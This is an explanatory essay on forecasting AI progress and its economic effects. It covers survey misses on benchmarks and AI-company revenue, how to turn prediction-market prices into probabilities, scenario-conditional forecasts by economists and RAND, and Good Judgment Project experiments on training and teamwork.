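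The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents called the benchmark hard but did not extrapolate its existing trend. Many others made their forecasts worse by expecting AI companies to withhold high scores, for fear that evidence of a model's hacking ability might attract scrutiny.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference. A year of benchmark results was therefore little help in judging whose long-run expectations were right, a problem the XPT's organisers also ran into.

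The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

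Epoch AI takes the weapons result as evidence that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. But the question was about OpenAI's rating, and Active Site's trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models in laboratory work. Respondents who doubted that AI would help novices could have been right about that even if they misjudged the rating.

### Why forecasters missed the revenue

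Revenue was the survey's largest miss in dollars and the most surprising one, since the deadline was only a year away and the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. The question asked for annualized revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anyone who forecast the total for 2025 instead would have given a lower number, because the companies were growing so fast. This misreading probably explains little of the error. Of respondents' 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague.

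The starting figure explains more of the miss. The organisers told respondents that current revenue was $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, while the outcome was about 4.8 times the December total. If respondents multiplied the figure they were given by a growth rate, the old figure made their forecasts too low by a factor of 1.36 and their low growth rate added a further factor of 1.40, so each accounts for about half of the miss.

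Epoch AI attributes the error more to underestimated growth than to the starting figure. Many respondents wrote that they were extending a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was also too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she had misread the question as asking for the full year's revenue, and that the year's total came very close to her number. She then realised that this was a coincidence, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected and would have given the same answer had she read the question correctly.

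Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges did, so the respondents seem to have had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty overall. The share was 58% for revenue and between 70% and 87% for the other six questions. All 111 revenue ranges concern a single outcome, so the low figure could reflect one unusual year.

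### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and coding uplift, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

Cotra published her own forecasts for many of the same quantities. She expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, the growth she believed the companies had achieved in 2025, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion.

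*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. The other two companies would need $60 billion between them to reach Cotra's central forecast, and only $10 billion to pass the bottom of her range. The outcome may also depend on how sales through partners are counted. News reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) attributed the difference to the earlier figure counting these sales in full, as Anthropic does. A question about combined revenue therefore has to specify one method for all the companies.

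For benchmarks, Cotra used an index that Epoch AI calculates from 37 tests. The best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169, in line with the trend. A score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the main FrontierMath problems, but she lowered that to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a test. By June, traders on the website Manifold were 99% sure that a model would reach at least 80% during 2026, so progress on FrontierMath had probably been faster than both Cotra's forecast and the trend.

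### From a price to a probability

The usual reading of a 70-cent price as a 70% chance is only approximate. The price is where buyers and sellers balance, which need not match traders' average belief. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites work by the economist Charles Manski on this gap.

Suppose 100 traders each stake $100. Seventy of them think an event has a 75% chance, and thirty think it has a 20% chance, so the average belief is 58.5%. If a "yes" contract costs 70 cents, the first group considers it cheap and spends $7,000 on 10,000 contracts. The second group considers "no" cheap at 30 cents and spends $3,000 on 10,000 contracts. The market balances at 70%, well above the average belief. A trader with more money would also have more influence, regardless of how much she knew.

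Long waits for a payout also distort prices. If a contract that pays out in two years trades at 5 cents, a trader who is certain the event won't happen can buy "no" for 95 cents and collect $1. This earns her about 2.6% a year, and unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she could easily earn more elsewhere. She may therefore not bother, and the price can stay at 5 cents even if informed people think the event is almost impossible. Many questions about AI have this problem because their deadlines are distant.

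### A million forecasts

In October 2026 a team under the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published in *PNAS* the largest test so far of whether market prices are calibrated. The test covered 1,014,122 forecasts from ten years of questions on the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold, and Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading.

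The forecasts were "overall highly calibrated" across the four platforms and many of the 12 subject areas, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that this calibration appears early in a question's life. It is already present after the first quarter of a contract's term, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Can the Future Be Predicted?* (2026, in Russian). Forecasts get more accurate after that mainly because their discrimination improves.

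In the exceptions, which matter more for AI, forecasters gave too much probability to events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to election events. The study has no separate result for AI, but if AI questions follow the pattern for technology, the probabilities on these sites will tend to be too high. The XPT's participants made the opposite error on AI benchmarks. The two findings may be compatible, because many technology questions ask whether a company will do something by a certain date, and companies are often late.

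Good calibration across all questions is only weak evidence of good calibration in a small category. Gilead told the Israeli newspaper Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics (*The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets*, in Hebrew). If 5,000 of the million questions were about AI and their probabilities were 20 points too high, the average over the whole set would be off by only a tenth of a point.

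Exchanges also choose what to list. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a smaller analysis, notes that Polymarket picks questions it expects people to trade, and that these may be easier to forecast. A question about an obscure AI benchmark is less likely to be listed.

### Calibration by subject and horizon

Le's study shows how much the meaning of a price can vary. He used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and fitted this equation to each group of trades:

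logit(P) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the price, P is the actual chance of the event, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. When a is zero, this is the extremizing formula from the first section, with b as the exponent. If b is above 1, prices were too close to 50%, and if b is below 1, they were too extreme.

Applying his values of b for Kalshi to a contract trading at 70 cents, and setting a to zero for simplicity, gives these probabilities:

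| Subject | One to two days before the contract closes | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 69% |

Prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50% in most subjects. Averaged over all groups, the calibration slope b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond one month. At 1.32, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a chance of about 5%, so the price of a long-range contract on an unlikely AI milestone may imply twice the milestone's actual chance.

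Political markets had the most consistent problem on both exchanges. Many of the smaller differences in the table may not be real, since Le cautiously estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. Le also has no AI category. On Polymarket, technology launches are grouped with celebrity events and internet memes under "other", which makes up 42.5% of the markets. Anyone correcting the price of an AI market in this way has to guess which subject the market resembles.

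### Markets on AI

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* collects dozens of yes-or-no predictions in one place. A copy from June 2026 gives these prices:

| Event by the end of 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| A model scores at least 80% on the main FrontierMath problems | 99% |
| METR's time horizon passes 20 hours | 96% |
| Anthropic lists its shares on a stock exchange | 94% |
| Some leading AI developer is worth at least $1 trillion | 89% |
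| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together raise capital spending by at least 30% | 87% |

Traders expected the investment boom to continue. But by June much of the relevant news was out and most of these prices implied near-certainty, so a good score would not be strong evidence of foresight. A fairer comparison with the surveys would use prices from January.

The market was also small, with 248 traders and a total volume of about 62,000 units of play money across all the predictions. By contrast, one Polymarket question on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic drew about $14 million, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

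Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* takes its question from AI Digest's 2026 survey and has a separate price for each range of possible answers. Traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months and only 5% to one above seven months, the long-run average. LEAP's experts made a forecast for the end of 2026 that matched a seven-month doubling time, so the market's 63 traders expected much faster progress than several hundred experts did. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave some support to the traders' view, finding that new models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024.

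This kind of market is more useful than a list of likely events because its prices form a whole distribution that someone can later score with the CRPS and compare with a fixed trend.

### Do markets beat simple models?

In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for American football games and films' box-office takings. The football model used home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, and the film model used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the model's for football and 6% smaller for films.

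The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages understate how well the markets forecast. A football model given only which team is at home does almost as well as one that is also given the teams' records. Adding the records improved the forecasts by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to the market improved them by another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep games close, which leaves little for any forecaster to predict.

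Goel and Reeves anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison using only games between a strong team and a weak one, where there was more to predict. The crudest model did worse, but the main prediction market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the win-loss model's.

Alexander replies that geopolitics must be more predictable than sport. The best football forecasts improved on 50% guesses by about 0.04 in Brier score, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved on them by 0.13. This shows that skilled people can do much better than 50% guesses, but not that they can beat a simple model. If most geopolitical questions resolve "no", a rule that always gives a low probability would achieve some of the same improvement. The professionals were still ahead of Metaculus's individual AI entrants in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

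Prediction markets have had mixed success against professional forecasters in economics. Klement on Investing's *Can prediction markets predict?* describes a study by Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright, which found that Kalshi's forecasts of U.S. interest rates were clearly better than those from financial futures and about as good as a survey of professional forecasters. Kalshi's forecasts had smaller errors than the economists' consensus for headline inflation but larger ones for core inflation and unemployment. Kalshi also has the advantage of prices that change daily, while the professional survey appears once a quarter.

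For many AI questions, a trend line is the equivalent of the win-loss model. It would have predicted 2025 revenue badly, and Cotra used it almost unchanged for her 2026 benchmark forecast. The football results suggest a market might improve on it by only a few per cent in ordinary years.

### Thin trading, disputed rules and insiders

Most markets attract little trading. The median contract in Le's Kalshi data had 47 trades over its lifetime, and the median on Polymarket was 390 for sports, cryptocurrency and politics together. Gilead warned in Globes that prices in small markets are easier to move, and that someone could use this before an election to create a false impression of momentum. A company that wanted investors to expect a successful listing would have a similar motive.

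Le found that prices in large political trades on Kalshi were further from the true frequencies of the outcomes than prices in small trades, although economists usually assume that people who bet a lot know a lot. The pattern did not hold reliably on Polymarket, and he doesn't claim to know its cause.

Prediction markets may not need real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) says he showed this in an experiment more than 20 years ago. His company Hypermind, which ran Open Philanthropy's AI questions in parallel with Metaculus, has resolved 1,141 markets since 2014. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), he reports an average calibration error of less than one percentage point. Independent confirmation would be useful because he has made his living from such markets for 25 years, but the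 *PNAS* study also found good calibration on platforms without real money.

Every market also depends on its resolution rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a Polymarket question on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's Supreme Leader. Under the rules, he would count as having ceased to be leader if something prevented him "from fulfilling his duties", which could include being stuck in a lift during an important meeting. Thousands of markets resolve each month, so some will depend on a case like this, and traders then have to forecast how the exchange will interpret its rules as well as what will happen. One option in the Manifold collection on AI, priced at 93%, is that the collection's creator "will think" computer use has improved significantly, so the price is a forecast of one person's opinion.

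Insider trading is a harder problem because it can make prices more accurate. Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. CNA's *The odds racket in prediction markets* describes well-founded concern that people with access to secrets are profiting on Polymarket and Kalshi. AI questions seem especially vulnerable because employees often know a model's release date, its benchmark scores or their company's plans to sell shares weeks before the public does.

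If such people trade, the price may be very accurate on the last day but no better than anyone else's guess a year earlier, when a forecast would have been most useful. Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings among the scandals of 2026. A manager who controls a release date could move it by a day to win a bet, and the question would still resolve correctly under its criteria.

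## Forecasts that depend on a scenario

Suppose a crowd of forecasters puts a 20% chance on AI causing mass unemployment by 2030. This forecast is of little use to a government considering a retraining programme, because it doesn't show how much the programme would lower the risk, or how much the risk would rise if AI progressed faster. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials use forecasts so little. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters assume that one thing happens and then forecast another.

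### Splitting a forecast and recombining it

The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If rapid AI progress has a 14% chance, and rapid progress together with high unemployment has a 3.5% chance, then the chance of high unemployment given rapid progress is 3.5/14, or 25%.

An overall forecast of a quantity is the average of its conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. The table below shows this calculation for U.S. economic growth up to 2030, using economists' forecasts collected for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

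| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median annual growth forecast | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.47 |

The economists' median forecast with no assumption about AI was 2.5%, almost identical to this total. (The two need not match exactly, because only means have to add up in this way and the growth figures are medians.)

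The overall growth forecast depends little on how likely economists think rapid AI progress is. If the probability of rapid progress doubled to 28% and those of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, expected growth would rise only from 2.5% to 2.6%. The overall forecast is therefore almost no guide to what economists expect from AI.

### The economists' study

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete on average. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, or 2.5%. These were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy specialists. The researchers usually combine the last two groups as "AI experts". They also recruited 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

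The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the economists as "leading". About 37% had published in one of the top five economics journals, but only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

The economists who responded were less experienced and more often European than the invited group as a whole, so the researchers reweighted the answers. They describe the effect as minimal, but it lowered two of their main forecasts, from 4% to 3.5% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress and from 58% to 55% for the share of adults in the labour force.

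The three scenarios were the ones LEAP used. In the slow one, AI can resolve most customer complaints but no car can drive itself everywhere. In the moderate one, AI could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can. In the rapid one, no human customer service worker, paralegal or bookkeeper outperforms AI, and AI agents could run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's 2025 salary. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents could still assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

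Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario most often in 2030, which avoids the confusion in LEAP between probabilities and vote shares. But the researchers showed them LEAP's earlier result, in which experts expected 48% of panelists to choose the moderate scenario. The economists' average probability for that scenario was 47%. A scenario expected to get 48% of the votes would probably have a much higher than 48% chance of coming first, so some respondents may have stayed close to the figure they were shown.

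All groups considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. Their average probabilities for it were 14% among economists, 16% among AI experts, 13% among superforecasters and 18% among the public. The median economist gave these forecasts:

| | Latest figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
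| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

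Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but expected growth to stay almost where it is. Their most common explanation was that businesses take decades to make full use of inventions such as electricity and computers. Some also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. The researchers suggest that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

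The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the naive baseline of "no change", but it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers collected for the same period. Those eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. If growth continues at its recent rate, the economists will have been more accurate than most of those forecasters, but a rule that ignored AI would have done just as well.

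Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected changes with historical precedents. According to the institute, the richest tenth of households last held 80% of U.S. wealth in 1939, and labour force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s. AI experts expected more growth than economists did if progress is rapid. They expected 5.3% in 2050, while the public expected 4.5% and superforecasters 4%. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed.

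Economists expected unemployment of only 5% in 2050, or 6% with rapid progress. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so their low participation figures imply that people will stop looking. Some of this pessimism is not about AI, since the economists forecast participation of only 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, while the Congressional Budget Office projects about 62%.

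The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030. LEAP's experts forecast 18%, even though they started from a lower figure.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI or because they disagree about the effects of the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree about AI itself. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in their respondents' forecasts.

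The researchers first fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's forecasts, once for the overall outcome and once for the rapid scenario. Respondents had not given full ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers merged these two and calculated the forecast that each person's other answers implied for them. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, which they consider 14% likely, must expect about 2.4% otherwise. The researchers dropped sets of answers that implied a negative variance, which is impossible.

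They then split the variance twice. The first split separates variation within each scenario from differences between the scenarios' average outcomes. The second, as in LEAP's analysis, separates each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. The researchers illustrate the resulting four parts with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

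The researchers pool A's and B's growth forecasts for the rapid scenario by giving A four times B's weight, since A considers that scenario four times as likely. The pooled forecast is 7.6% for the rapid scenario and, by the same method, 2.24% otherwise. The researchers can isolate the disagreement about AI progress by combining these pooled forecasts with each person's own probability of the rapid scenario. Expected growth is 4.4% using A's probability of 40% and 2.8% using B's probability of 10%, and the gap can only come from their different views of AI progress. The researchers isolate the disagreement about the effects of that progress by comparing the original growth forecasts within each scenario, which are 8% for A and 6% for B in the rapid scenario, and 2% for A and 2.4% for B in the other.

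| Share of total variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

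Among the real economists, disagreement about AI's effects contributed over 50 times as much variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about its progress. As standard deviations, disagreement about effects amounts to about 0.6 percentage points of growth, and disagreement about progress to less than 0.1. Most of the variance came from the typical economist's own high uncertainty about growth, rather than from either kind of disagreement.

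This ratio overstates the case against Cunningham. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides the economists' widest disagreement about AI, since a quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The method counts the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. But economists expected growth to differ by only 0.6 points between those two scenarios, so a rough calculation puts the hidden disagreement at about 0.2 points, still well below 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different kinds of rapid progress, such as with or without capable robots.

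The result also depends on who took part. When nearly all participants think AI has little effect on growth, their disagreements about AI can't change their growth forecasts much. A sample with more people who expect 20% or 30% growth from advanced AI could give a different result.

However, a comparison with LEAP supports the main finding for economists. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the figure in the main study. Even so, the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups.

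### Joining scenarios to probabilities

In scenario planning, analysts describe several possible futures in detail and ask what each would require of them. They often don't assign probabilities to these futures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to combine scenario planning with crowd forecasting on Foretell, a site it launched in June 2020 to explore what technology and security would look like in 2025 (CSET, *Introducing Foretell*, 2020).

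*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) built scenarios around two uncertainties, tension between the U.S. and China and the fortunes of the AI industry. It broke each scenario into measurable trends, and the crowd predicted the near-term ones. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) presented the results as a way to link such forecasts to the larger scenarios. CSET's *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship* also used the crowd to settle disagreements between experts about the U.S. military's relationship with Silicon Valley.

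Conditional probabilities show how much a trend or event should change someone's mind about a scenario. Suppose an analyst gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance. She thinks AI has a 90% chance of completing multiweek software projects by some date if progress is rapid, and a 30% chance otherwise. If AI does complete them, the probability of the rapid scenario becomes

(0.14 × 0.9) / (0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.3) = 33%

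If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2%. An indicator that was equally likely in every scenario would leave the probability at 14%, even if the achievement was impressive.

In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme for the U.S. government run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. RAND ran a public platform with several thousand forecasters from 2024 until it closed the site in 2026. It still advises on forecasting and uses commercial platforms to collect predictions.

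RAND's method starts by breaking a strategic question into smaller ones that forecasters can answer. In its example, a client wants to know how to position NATO forces in Poland. RAND turns this into the question of how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state by 2027, and then into narrower ones, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. It later combines the answers, a step it calls recomposition.

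Recomposition works only if some of the smaller questions are conditional. Suppose forecasters give Russia a 40% chance of rebuilding its forces in time, and put the chance of an invasion at 5% if it does and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.3%, which couldn't be calculated from the 40% alone. To find out whether moving troops to Poland would make an invasion less likely, which is what the client most needs to know, RAND would have to ask for separate forecasts with and without the troops.

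### RAND's case for planning around scenarios

Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their RAND report, want governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios instead of relying on a single date. They point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They argue that governments should likewise plan for AI scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are not yet adequately prepared for.

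They propose watching several indicators, each related to a dispute about the future of AI:

| Indicator | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce general intelligence |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly new abilities change the economy |
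| Cost of training runs, and the improvement they bring | Whether spending more still produces better models |
| Performance on tasks such as hacking | Whether AI knowledge is becoming a practical security threat |

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners revisit any strategy that assumes AGI is far away if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or does more than half of AI research. They don't want these thresholds to trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and governments changed little in response. They also recommend matching the response to the evidence. Security agencies should act once an AI system has a dangerous ability, even if the system isn't on sale yet. Labour policy can wait for changes in employment, provided that governments build the support programmes in advance.

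This approach is sensible for measures that are useful in every scenario, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. Many measures are useful in only one, and then planners need to know how probable that scenario is, not just that it is plausible. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage under rapid progress, it is worth buying only if rapid progress has more than a 5% chance. The average economist and the average superforecaster would both pay, but someone who gave the scenario 2% would not. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that planners can justify almost any safety spending by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

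Planners who drop probabilities are also harder to hold to account, because nobody can score a list of plausible futures. RAND's forecasting service now offers numerical forecasts combined with scenario development.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of its own policy. Suppose nobody yet knows whether the next generation of AI will be dangerous, and officials are considering strict licensing. The numbers here are invented:

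| | AI is dangerous (20% chance) | AI is fairly safe (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government introduces licensing | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious accident with licensing | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a serious accident without licensing | 30% | 2% |

Licensing reduces the risk of an accident whether or not AI is dangerous. But a forecaster who knows all these numbers will correctly put the chance of an accident at 14% if the government introduces licensing and 3.5% if it doesn't. The government is much more likely to act if AI is dangerous, so licensing is also evidence of danger. To find the effect of licensing, the forecaster has to keep the probability that AI is dangerous the same with and without it. If the government were certain to introduce licensing whether or not AI is dangerous, the chance of an accident would be 4.8%, compared with 7.6% if it were certain not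 to.

The same problem affects the best-known number from the economists' study, the estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate roughly 10 million jobs by 2050. The researchers subtracted the participation forecast for rapid progress (55.0%) from the one for slow progress (59.2%). Applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the difference is 11 million, which they rounded down. They attribute the loss to AI in their abstract, but warn in a footnote that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. A long investment boom, for example, might speed up AI research and also make more people rich enough to retire early.

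The researchers dealt with the problem more directly when they asked about six government policies, telling respondents to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt it. The median economist expected that support for retraining would raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or by 1 point if AI progress is rapid, and that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower it by 2 points in both cases. These answers are closer to what a government needs, provided that respondents managed to follow the instruction.

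People's forecasts of a policy's effects don't determine whether they support it. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy, but only 14% of them wanted one, compared with 57% of the public.

Another approach is to have experts spell out the causal steps behind their forecasts. According to the *Conference Report* from Threshold 2030, a conference on AI and the economy, participants did causal modelling and forecasting exercises on three scenarios.

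### When the condition never happens

At the end of 2030, a panel can choose only one scenario as the best match, so at most one set of the economists' conditional forecasts can be scored against events. The economists estimate an 86% chance that it won't be the rapid set, which contains their most striking predictions. The policy forecasts are even less likely to be scored. They assume that the U.S. adopts exactly one of the six policies by the end of 2026, and the median economist gave a universal basic income less than a 1% chance of adoption by then.

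Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. Honest reporting remains the best strategy under a proper scoring rule, but the incentive is weak. A respondent who gives rapid progress a 14% chance has only about a seventh as much to gain from thinking carefully about a forecast that depends on it as from thinking carefully about an ordinary question. Conditional forecasts by AI systems are just as hard to check.

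Some errors in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. For example, someone who expects growth below 3.5% in every scenario can't consistently expect 4% overall. Karger and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies and invited respondents to correct them. They also asked respondents to forecast U.S. unemployment and inflation for March 2026, to see who predicts the ordinary economy well. Neither test shows who understands an economy transformed by AI.

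Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, an observation about progress in computer chips that became an industry target, which helped make it true. A warning can have the opposite effect. If economists predict severe job losses and the government prevents them, an unconditional forecast will look wrong. A forecast that applied only "if the government does nothing" would not be unfairly marked wrong, but nobody could score it because its condition was not met.

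## Experiments on what improves a forecast

LEAP, the XPT and Metaculus differ in who takes part, how much participants talk to each other and how the organisers combine the answers, so comparing their track records can't show which of these features makes forecasts better. Researchers can test this with experiments that change one feature at a time and assign people to the versions at random. The largest experiments of this kind took place in the IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters.

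### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project began its first year with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how they randomly assigned 1,593 of these people to nine groups, which combined three levels of training with three ways of working. (The rest traded in prediction markets.)

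Some participants had no training. Some spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine a wider range of futures. Others spent the same time on "probability training", which taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average existing estimates, extend trends and avoid overconfidence. Some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and the rest discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25.

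The project asked 199 questions between September 2011 and April 2013, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The table shows individuals' average Brier scores for forecasts made midway through the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their scores to match the scale used so far.

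| Lower is better | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| In a team, no training | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| In a superforecaster team | | 0.095 |

A 45-minute lesson in probability improved the scores of people working alone by 8–10%. Teamwork improved untrained people's scores by about 18%, and training and teamwork together improved scores by 25–28%. These are gains in individual forecasts, before any averaging.

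The team effect is partly due to training, because team members also learned how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively. People who worked alone but saw others' forecasts did better than those who didn't see them, though not as well as the teams, so some of the benefit of a team may come just from knowing what others think.

Training helped teams less consistently. In the second year, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones in a question's first week (0.20 against 0.19) and did equally well in its last week. But some of the "untrained" people had taken the other course the year before, which may have hidden part of the effect.

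### Selecting people

For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of 12. These superforecasters scored about a third better than trained people in ordinary teams. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those of untrained individuals in the final week.

This comparison was not randomized, and the groups differed in more than how they were selected. The superforecasters had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The number of forecasts matters because the project averaged scores over the days a question stayed open. The researchers would have had to leave some of the top performers in ordinary teams to separate the effect of talent from the effects of teammates and effort.

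*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that the top performers did not fall back towards the average in two successive years, so luck alone can't explain their accuracy.

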